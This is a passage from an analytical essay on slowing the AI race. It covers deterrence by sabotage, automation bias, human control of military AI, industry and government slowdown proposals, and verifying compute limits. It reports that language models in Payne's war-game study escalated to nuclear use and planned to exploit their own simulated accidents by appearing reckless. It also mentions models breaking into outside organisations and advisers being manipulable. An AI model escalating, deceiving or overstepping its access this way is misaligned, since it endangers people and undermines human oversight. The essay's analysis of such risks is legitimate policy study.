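Sabotage could begin with covert operations that spoil a training run and escalate to cyberattacks or physical strikes on computers and power supplies. To keep mutual deterrence stable, its proponents want governments to explain in advance which steps would bring which response, and to build data centres far from cities. *Against racing to AGI* describes the attraction of mutual deterrence as slowing both sides down, when a race would speed them up.

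Under MAIM, a government threatens to attack a rival's AI project preventively, so it has to act on a forecast of what that project will become, whereas under nuclear deterrence it threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see.

It is hard to decide what should trigger the attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal published by AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point to the moment when a state gives AI systems broad freedom to design their successors with minimal human oversight. But companies seem to be approaching that point gradually. Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and nobody has proposed attacking Anthropic in response.

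*Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that any such plan works only if AI development passes through a stage that other states can detect, and at which stopping it would still prevent superintelligence. David Abecassis wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably monitoring a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes.

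An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 large AI projects cross the forbidden line. A spy agency detects 40 of them but also raises the alarm over 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 40 of its 135 warnings, about 30 percent, are then correct. Let *q* be the chance that a warning is correct, *a* the chance that an attack stops the project, *L* the loss this would prevent, *b* the chance that the attack starts a war, and *W* the cost of the war. Attacking is worthwhile only if:

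*q* × *a* × *L* > *b* × *W*

With *a* = 0.5, *L* = 100, *b* = 0.1 and *W* = 200, the left side is 15 and the right side is 20, so the government does nothing, and a rival that knows this has little reason to fear an attack. If the agency cut its false alarms from 95 to 19, about 68 percent of its warnings would be correct, the left side would rise to 34, and the threat would become credible. About one attack in three would still hit a harmless project.

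The attack also has to work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of three RAND researchers who had criticised the proposal earlier, argues that the basic threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Hackers might ruin a training run, but the developer could start again from a saved copy. In the example, if the attack's chance of success fell from 0.5 to 0.25, even warnings from the better spy agency wouldn't justify it.

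*Against racing to AGI* argues that if developers protected their systems well enough to stop cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on threats to fire missiles and would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalation from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres or chip factories, and expresses considerable uncertainty about how stable such a regime would be.

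Like Kennedy's blockade, covert sabotage could gain time without ruling out stronger measures. But Kennedy could see Soviet ships turning back, while a saboteur might never learn whether spoiling a training run had mattered. The victim might also mistake a limited attack for the first stage of a war.

Critics also doubt that governments would act in time. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis and the researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney think powerful states may lack the foresight to consider such aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that national security officials will understand the stakes, and that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. They therefore see the choice as between sabotage with agreed limits and sabotage without them. The critics have good reasons not to rely on MAIM for safety, but a frightened government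 might still sabotage its rival's data centres, so agreed limits could be useful even if the deterrent is weak.

### What Petrov knew

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether he thought the warning was real. The computer rated it as highly reliable, but Petrov reported a malfunction.

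He later said he had been far from certain. But he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he knew the satellite system was new and had faults. Ground radar also showed no missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

Petrov may not have prevented a war single-handedly, despite popular accounts. He couldn't have launched anything himself, and Soviet leaders might have waited for more evidence even if he had reported an attack. But he did stop a false warning from going further, and he could do so because he knew things that weren't in the computer's message. An officer with only that message would have had no grounds for doubting it.

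### Why people defer to machines

People often trust a machine even when they have better information, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated aircraft. Some had a computer that pointed out important changes and was usually right. When it missed one, students with the computer responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. Many also followed the computer's wrong advice when it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate.

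Training reduces this tendency but may not remove it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. A government official who has used AI for a few months might be in the middle group.

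In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the identification and fired, killing both airmen. There was formally a human in the loop, since a person had approved the shot.

Rendall and colleagues fear that leaders in a nuclear crisis might also rely too heavily on AI advice. They add that an enemy might manipulate the system giving that advice, since researchers have repeatedly shown that frontier models can be manipulated this way.

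### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, supervisors of the American stock market had no chance to accept or reject a machine's advice, because the machines were trading with one another. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster.

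The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, about 9 percent, and regained most of the loss within about twenty minutes. Some shares in large companies briefly sold for a cent. American regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, and people still disagree about how much the original sale contributed.

An automatic rule on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped the fall in the futures market. At 2:45 and 28 seconds, it paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. So people did control the outcome, but mostly through a rule they had written beforehand and their power to reverse trades afterwards.

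Regulators added more automatic trading pauses after the crash. An AI developer could likewise set its systems to pause when agents contact an unexpected computer or start exchanging an unusual number of messages. Such a pause does little harm if the alarm is false, but nobody can cancel a missile launch or recall a stolen model the way an exchange can cancel trades.

### Promises to keep people in charge

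In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement by the leaders of the United States and China. They did not sign a treaty or provide for inspections.

By July 2026, several other nations had given similar assurances, according to a factsheet that Rendall and colleagues cite from the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect this limit. Automation might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground and feared that a first strike would kill its leaders. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" is a precedent. It was a system for retaliating even if an attack had destroyed the leadership, although in most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to give the final order.

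Trump and Xi appear to have extended the principle when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

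These promises rule out the most extreme arrangement, in which a computer launches weapons by itself, and each government can hold the other to a simple principle that both have stated publicly. But the 2024 understanding covers only the decision to fire. It would allow an AI system to identify incoming missiles, estimate the enemy's intentions, rank the possible responses and leave a president two minutes to choose one.

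### What happened when AI models played the leaders

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives some idea of the advice such a president might receive. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had AI models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all.

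Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended move and then chose its actual one, which could be anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one and told only the side that had made the move.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. After nuclear threats and attacks, the opponent de-escalated in only a quarter of the 268 cases where Payne could observe the response.

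In games with a time limit, GPT-5.2's median peak on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175, the level of nuclear posturing, to 900, above a threat of strategic nuclear attack. It won six of its eight games with a time limit against other models and lost all four of its open-ended ones. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, and some models planned to exploit their own accident by appearing reckless instead of trying to explain it. Khrushchev and Kennedy, by contrast, wrote to each other about the American plane that had strayed over Siberia.

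The rules of the game explain part of this. The side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and a big enough gain won the game, so a model that made concessions was playing badly. Payne also made one of the leaders a risk-taker and told some players that they might not get another opportunity. No humans played by the same rules, so the nuclear strikes can't show that AI models are more aggressive than human leaders. But Payne cites an earlier study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China.

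Many of the differences between models are uncertain because there were only 21 games. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have changed how GPT-5.2 played. Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to simulated accidents in his main text, but describes them as the model's own choice in several footnotes.

Other research also suggests that a lot depends on which model a government uses. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 short scenarios based on simple games, many of them about conflicts such as an arms race in autonomous weapons. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the action with the best combined result for both sides 98 percent of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2 percent of the time. The average across all games and models was 61 percent. GPT-5.1, one of the models tested,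 wrote the scenarios and judged which were good enough to keep, so the scenarios may differ from real dilemmas.

Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His results are more relevant to a government that asks a model for advice. A model that recommends restraint in a peacetime exercise might recommend a nuclear strike when officials tell it they have twelve hours left, and they would probably first give it such a deadline in a real crisis.

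### Could AI make a crisis safer?

AI might also have helped in 1962. It could have translated Khrushchev's letter of 26 October in seconds. It might have warned Kennedy's advisers that a routine flight near the North Pole was still scheduled, or recognised that the missile on a radar screen in New Jersey came from a training tape. The stress of working in a submarine at 65°C would not have affected its judgement either.

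Rendall and colleagues set out this case, though they worry more about the dangers. An advanced AI might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that lead people to misjudge an enemy, and it could help check whether states are keeping an arms control agreement. They cite the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who argues in her essay in the Perry World House volume that faster progress towards AGI could make the world more stable.

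Some of the experiments support this. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Cobben and colleagues found that changing the rules of their games improved the results by up to 31 percent, and that adding a mediator worked best. A neutral system that both governments trusted might mediate in a similar way, although they could find it as hard to trust the system as to trust each other.

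AI is likely to help most with questions whose answers people can check. Officials can check a translation against another one or count the ships in a photograph, but they can't check a prediction of what a foreign leader will do tomorrow. A confident prediction from an AI might also discourage them from asking someone like Thompson, who knew Khrushchev personally. In earlier work that Rendall and colleagues cite, Payne himself suggested that an AI built to assume its opponents were purely rational might have made mistakes in 1962 that the human leaders avoided.

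Calm isn't always an advantage in a crisis. Payne thinks intense fear contributed to Kennedy's and Khrushchev's caution, and that a model might not feel it. So the best use of AI in a crisis is probably to give frightened people better information and more time to decide. They lose that time if both sides use faster analysis to act sooner.

### What human control requires

A human decision-maker needs time to think. If one employee has to approve 1,200 requests an hour from a group of AI agents, the employee has three seconds for each and will approve nearly all of them. A developer can create more time by restricting what agents may do and pausing them automatically when something unusual happens. A nuclear power can give its leaders more time by keeping weapons that would survive a first strike, so that they don't have to launch because of a warning alone.

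The person also needs an independent way to check the machine. Petrov had the radar and his own idea of what an attack would look like. An engineer who investigates a suspicious model by asking it, or another copy of it, to explain its behavior has no such check.

Engineers with the authority to halt a training run will probably hesitate to use it unless managers have made clear that a false alarm won't ruin their careers. In a close race, managers also have a reason to delay a halt. Governments face a similar problem when backing down looks like weakness, which is why, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy kept secret his agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey.

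Finally, the order to stop has to work. In 1962, Moscow couldn't reach its submarine. A company that switches off its main model may also lose its monitoring, unless its controls are separate from the systems they are meant to stop. A shutdown also affects only computers that somebody still controls, so a developer has to restrict a new model's access before it knows whether the model is dangerous.

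## What could slow the race?

A company can slow down on its own, but its rivals may keep going. Governments could make nearly everyone slow down at once, but only if they wanted to and could check that the others were complying. Most of what companies and states have tried so far falls between these two approaches.

### One company slows down

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic wanted better security and closer alignment before training the next generation. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees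 are joining them. Smaller research projects continue, so the company will recover some of the lost time.

Most earlier pauses followed an accident, so this one is better evidence that a developer will slow down as a precaution, although Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations earlier in the year.

Companies often fear that investors will punish a delay. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 16 percent that day, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the article. A broker also began recommending the shares that day and a major stock index added them, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean investors welcomed the delay. They didn't punish it, though a delay of many months would be a harder test.

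Anthropic's restraint doesn't remove its rivals' reasons to hurry, and in Gan's model the other developers slowed down only partly when one held back.

### Helping a rival or sharing the prize

A company can also try to make losing the race less painful. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2018 charter, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it if that project came close to succeeding first. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within the next two years. OpenAI would judge both that chance and whether the project was safety-conscious, and nobody could force it to conclude that a rival qualified. There is no sign that OpenAI has ever acted on the promise.

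Sharing the winnings would give the loser a reason to let a careful leader finish. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose rival is 0.3 behind and has an enmity of 1 can afford a safety level of only 0.3. Suppose the winner has to give the loser a share σ of what a safe success is worth. If the leader's safety level is *s* and its lead is Δ, the runner-up can expect (1 − σ)(*s* − Δ) from overtaking and σ*s* from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore raise its safety to:

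*s* = Δ(1 − σ)/(1 − 2σ)

A loser's share of 10 percent raises the leader's safety level only from 0.3 to about 0.34. A share of 25 percent raises it to 0.45, and 40 percent raises it to 0.9. The loser's share also had to be close to half in Tan's model, so a small share would hardly slow anyone down.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines a related promise by developers to donate much of any extremely large profit to good causes. In its model, firms often benefit from joining, and they join more readily when the race is more dangerous. They would have to sign before anyone knew who would win, because the likely winner would have the least reason to share.

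A promise to share the winner's profits also works only if the winner keeps it. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' profit to 100 times what they had put in and promised anything beyond that to its non-profit parent. It replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares when it restructured in 2025. A company with a decisive advantage could break such a promise even more easily, because courts might be unable to enforce it.

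### What the companies have proposed together

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 couldn't set their companies' pace. But a manager who assumes that everyone at a rival company wants to race may reconsider after seeing hundreds of its staff ask for a joint slowdown. That change of belief can matter a great deal in a trust dilemma.

Employees have some power because few people can do their jobs. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that by late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

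On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company, with enough access to see how it trains and uses its models.
- The companies coordinate how fast they advance.
- Governments cooperate worldwide.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the essay. Zuckerberg was the main exception, suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

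Letting outside evaluators into AI companies could reduce secrecy, which Fudenberg and Koh found makes restraint harder to sustain, but it wouldn't make speed any less profitable. The evaluators would need permission to tell outsiders what they saw, because reporting only to the company they evaluate wouldn't reassure its competitors.

OpenAI made a different proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improved. Before moving up a level, a developer would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough, starting with people's ability to see and understand what the model is doing.

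A limit of this kind needs a measure of intelligence. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and has promised to publish its results regularly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity is also a poor measure of how well a model can deceive people or carry out a long plan. According to the Chinese UA.News article, the proposal doesn't explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

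### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Within days of the September endorsements, paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind in a federal court in California. They claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down and gave customers less than they had paid for. *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat the public replies to Amodei as the agreement and cite the July statement as evidence that the coordination started earlier. Their lawyer also argues that private deals between profit-seeking companies are a dangerous way to control AI.

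American law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, but it allows them to watch one another and reach the same decision separately. Four similar posts may therefore not be enough to prove an illegal agreement. A signed agreement to delay training would be much riskier legally, and *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that competition lawyers fear a collective slowdown could count as an illegal agreement.

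Companies that agree to slow down for the sake of safety might still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court thought anyone who believed competition itself was harmful should take the argument to Congress. Judges have reason to be suspicious, because an agreement to slow innovation can hurt the public as easily as protect it. In 1969 the US government accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting guilt.

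Antitrust law allows companies to lobby together for a law requiring a pause, and a pause required by law isn't a private conspiracy. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Congress could write a narrow exemption that allowed developers to share safety findings and agree on when to halt training but still forbade them to discuss prices.

### The White House Accord

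The US government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that commits them to four layers of checks. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes them:

1. Controls during training and use track how models behave in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and keep them from getting into other computer systems.
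2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. Outside auditors check the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board reads the audits and enforces repairs.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the administration met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines. The companies are to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026. They are to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, and their board committees should have met by then.

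The accord could change a manager's incentives a little. A fault is harder to ignore once an auditor has put it in writing, and ignoring it would look bad in court after an accident. But each company hires its own auditor, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. The people who enforce repairs sit on the company's board and normally answer to its shareholders.

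The accord also has no limit on the speed of development, no test that a model must pass before release and no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. The accord covers six American companies and leaves out Chinese developers, Europe's Mistral and everyone who builds on downloadable models. In Gan's model, audits that led every developer to spend far more on safety still left the chance of catastrophe above one half.

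The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several AI companies. It can compel executives to testify and hand over documents, so it might uncover the kind of evidence about shortened tests that investigators had in the Boeing case. A new group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, is studying how existing liability laws apply to AI. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Liability makes an accident more expensive for the company that causes it, but it takes effect only after the accident, and only if someone survives to sue and the company can still pay.

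### Laws with penalties

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and require it to restrict or withdraw the model. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from 2025, under which they should not proceed with a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable. Each developer decides what is acceptable, subject to the Commission's review.

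These rules make a careless release in Europe less profitable. A company could still release a model elsewhere first, and the law applies less clearly to a model used only within the developer's own research department.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither state requires developers to get official approval before training or releasing a model. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have come closer to such a requirement by prohibiting the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

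SB 53 also allows a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own framework. That makes published promises enforceable in court, but it gives companies a reason to promise less. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing may be a coincidence, and $1 million is a small sum for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

### A waiting period before models build models

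In his second essay, published with the news of Anthropic's delay, Amodei asks Congress for much stronger rules. Developers would have to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. The government or licensed auditors would test the models and could block a release. Developers would also have to accept embedded evaluators. The law would restrict AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement, and bar companies from training or deploying models above a given capability level without matching safeguards.

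The most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to help develop later ones. A regulator could extend it, and some safety work would be exempt. Amodei also describes a 14-day wait after training, during which the company could use the model only for safety, alignment and security work. He compares these delays to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

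A waiting period before a new model can help build the next one could limit how far a hidden fault spreads. In the earlier example, a new model was built every two months and the fault took six months to find, so the faulty model helped build three successors before researchers found the fault. With a 90-day wait, the faulty model could start helping only after three months, and its first successor would be ready after five. When researchers found the fault a month later, there would be only one successor, and it would still be in its own waiting period.

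This benefit depends on somebody studying the model during the wait and on the law requiring the same wait of every competitor. A company that waited 90 days while its rivals did not wait would fall further behind with each generation. By early December, Congress had passed no such law.

### Who would pay for a slowdown?

David Sacks, now co-chair of Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders write rules that suit themselves. He argues that large developers can afford audits, while companies making small, specialised models can't. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, has also warned companies not to use safety to build a "moat" against competitors.

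Amodei says that the rules should cover only companies whose models are at or near the frontier, but he leaves the threshold to regulators. A high threshold would spare most start-ups, though it might also miss a small model that people can download and strip of its safeguards. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that a slowdown would also help the leading companies financially, since each new model costs far more than the last.

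The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. He thinks industries usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument about AI is public, which gives business less power. This is a fair point about the debate, but it doesn't apply to how bills are drafted. In October a bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked, and one of its lobbyists then promised to revise the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. Companies with a financial interest can propose good rules, but someone without that interest should set the threshold.

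A slowdown would also harm the public if it delayed new medicines. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that an aligned superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then result in 30 million deaths that it could have prevented. A catastrophe that killed everyone would mean about 8 billion deaths, so the delay would, on average, save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

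In Gan's model, a shared rule that allowed an extra year reduced the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1 percent should oppose the delay, because it could reduce the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points. The calculation counts only people alive today. A limit on new models would still let doctors and researchers use the existing ones.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

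No American or European law can slow down a developer in China. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence".

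In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to use their dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out.

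Trump ruled out international limits on AI at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Xi called for coordination against safety risks and wanted AI to stay under human control. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither that account nor the September text includes a Chinese offer to slow down.

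The day after the summit, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Trump also said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but none that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). The same day, Bessent announced a promise to keep people involved in major military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it.

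Trump's statements may be less contradictory than they sound, because he could reject worldwide rules and still accept a deal with China alone. So far, though, the two governments have agreed only to talk. The incident channel, like the hotline of 1963, could keep an accident from becoming a war, and an exchange of testing methods could make both countries' models safer. Neither would change what a country gains by being first, and Bessent said after the summit that America "must stay ahead".

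### What inspectors could count

A government that slowed down would want to know whether its rival had done the same. Inspectors could check chips and data centres fairly well. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips there and track them to the data centres. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment, and large sites use a lot of electricity, which could also help inspectors find them.

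Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁷ calculations. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, working at 40 percent of its top speed for 100 days, does about 3.5 × 10²¹ calculations, so a banned run would need about 289,000 chips to finish in that time. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the site would be hard to hide because it would need about 405 megawatts, as much as some 300,000 American homes.

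Algorithms are much harder to find. A better one may be a few pages of code in a researcher's head, and it lets a developer train the same model with less computing power. Under the table's assumptions, better algorithms reduce the calculations needed by two thirds each year.

| Years after the treaty | Chips needed for the same capability | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 289,000 | 405 megawatts |
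| 2 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 4 | 3,600 | 5 megawatts |

After four years, the project would fit into an ordinary data centre. A fixed limit of 10²⁷ calculations would no longer prevent anyone from building the dangerous model, so the treaty would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research as well.

Even a declared data centre could be doing something forbidden. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to check that the records matched the fingerprints. They wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a developer secretly used 2,000 of its 100,000 chips, a random check of 150 would include at least one of them with a probability of:

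1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95 percent

This works only for chips that inspectors know about, so they would have to count them from the factory onwards. It also assumes that the developer can't falsify the fingerprints, and engineers haven't yet shown that chips could resist tampering by a determined state. Amodei's waiting period would be even harder to verify abroad, because a model doing AI research uses the same chips as one answering customers. Embedded evaluators might notice the difference, but China and the United States would be reluctant to let in each other's evaluators.

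Informants could reveal some violations that inspectors miss. A secret project needs many skilled people, and any of them might talk, especially if the treaty protected and rewarded them. A sudden rise in electricity use, missing chips or leading researchers who stop publishing would give inspectors a reason to look more closely. Inspectors only have to catch a violation before the cheat gains a useful lead. If they would discover a secret project within three months, its owner would have at most three months of undisturbed work before the other side resumed its own.

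The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests left out those that were hard to verify. Other countries could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but checking for underground tests seemed to require inspectors on site. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year and the United States wanted at least seven, so they excluded underground tests. An early AI agreement might likewise cover the largest training runs and leave the rest for later. Like the test ban, it would reduce one danger while the competition continued.

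### Countries that don't join

Private researchers have drafted several plans for a coordinated slowdown, including *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) and a 2025 draft agreement from MIRI. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead a group of countries that limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban would deal with the problem in the table, but governments would have to police what scientists work on, which many people would find harder to accept than inspections of data centres.

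The United States and China could start an agreement to slow the race without every other country's consent. By Miailhe's rough estimate, they together have about 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. A country outside the agreement couldn't quickly overtake them, and countries that make chips could refuse to supply it.

American diplomats are already organising suppliers, although for a different purpose. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The signatories don't include Taiwan, which has major chip factories, or the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. China didn't sign either. It has reason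 to see such a group as an attempt to hold it back, but would see the same controls differently if it helped to run them.

An outsider could still steal a finished model, or wait until better algorithms brought the forbidden capability within its reach. The agreement would then have given its members some extra years. Whether those were enough would depend on how much they had learned about controlling AI by then.
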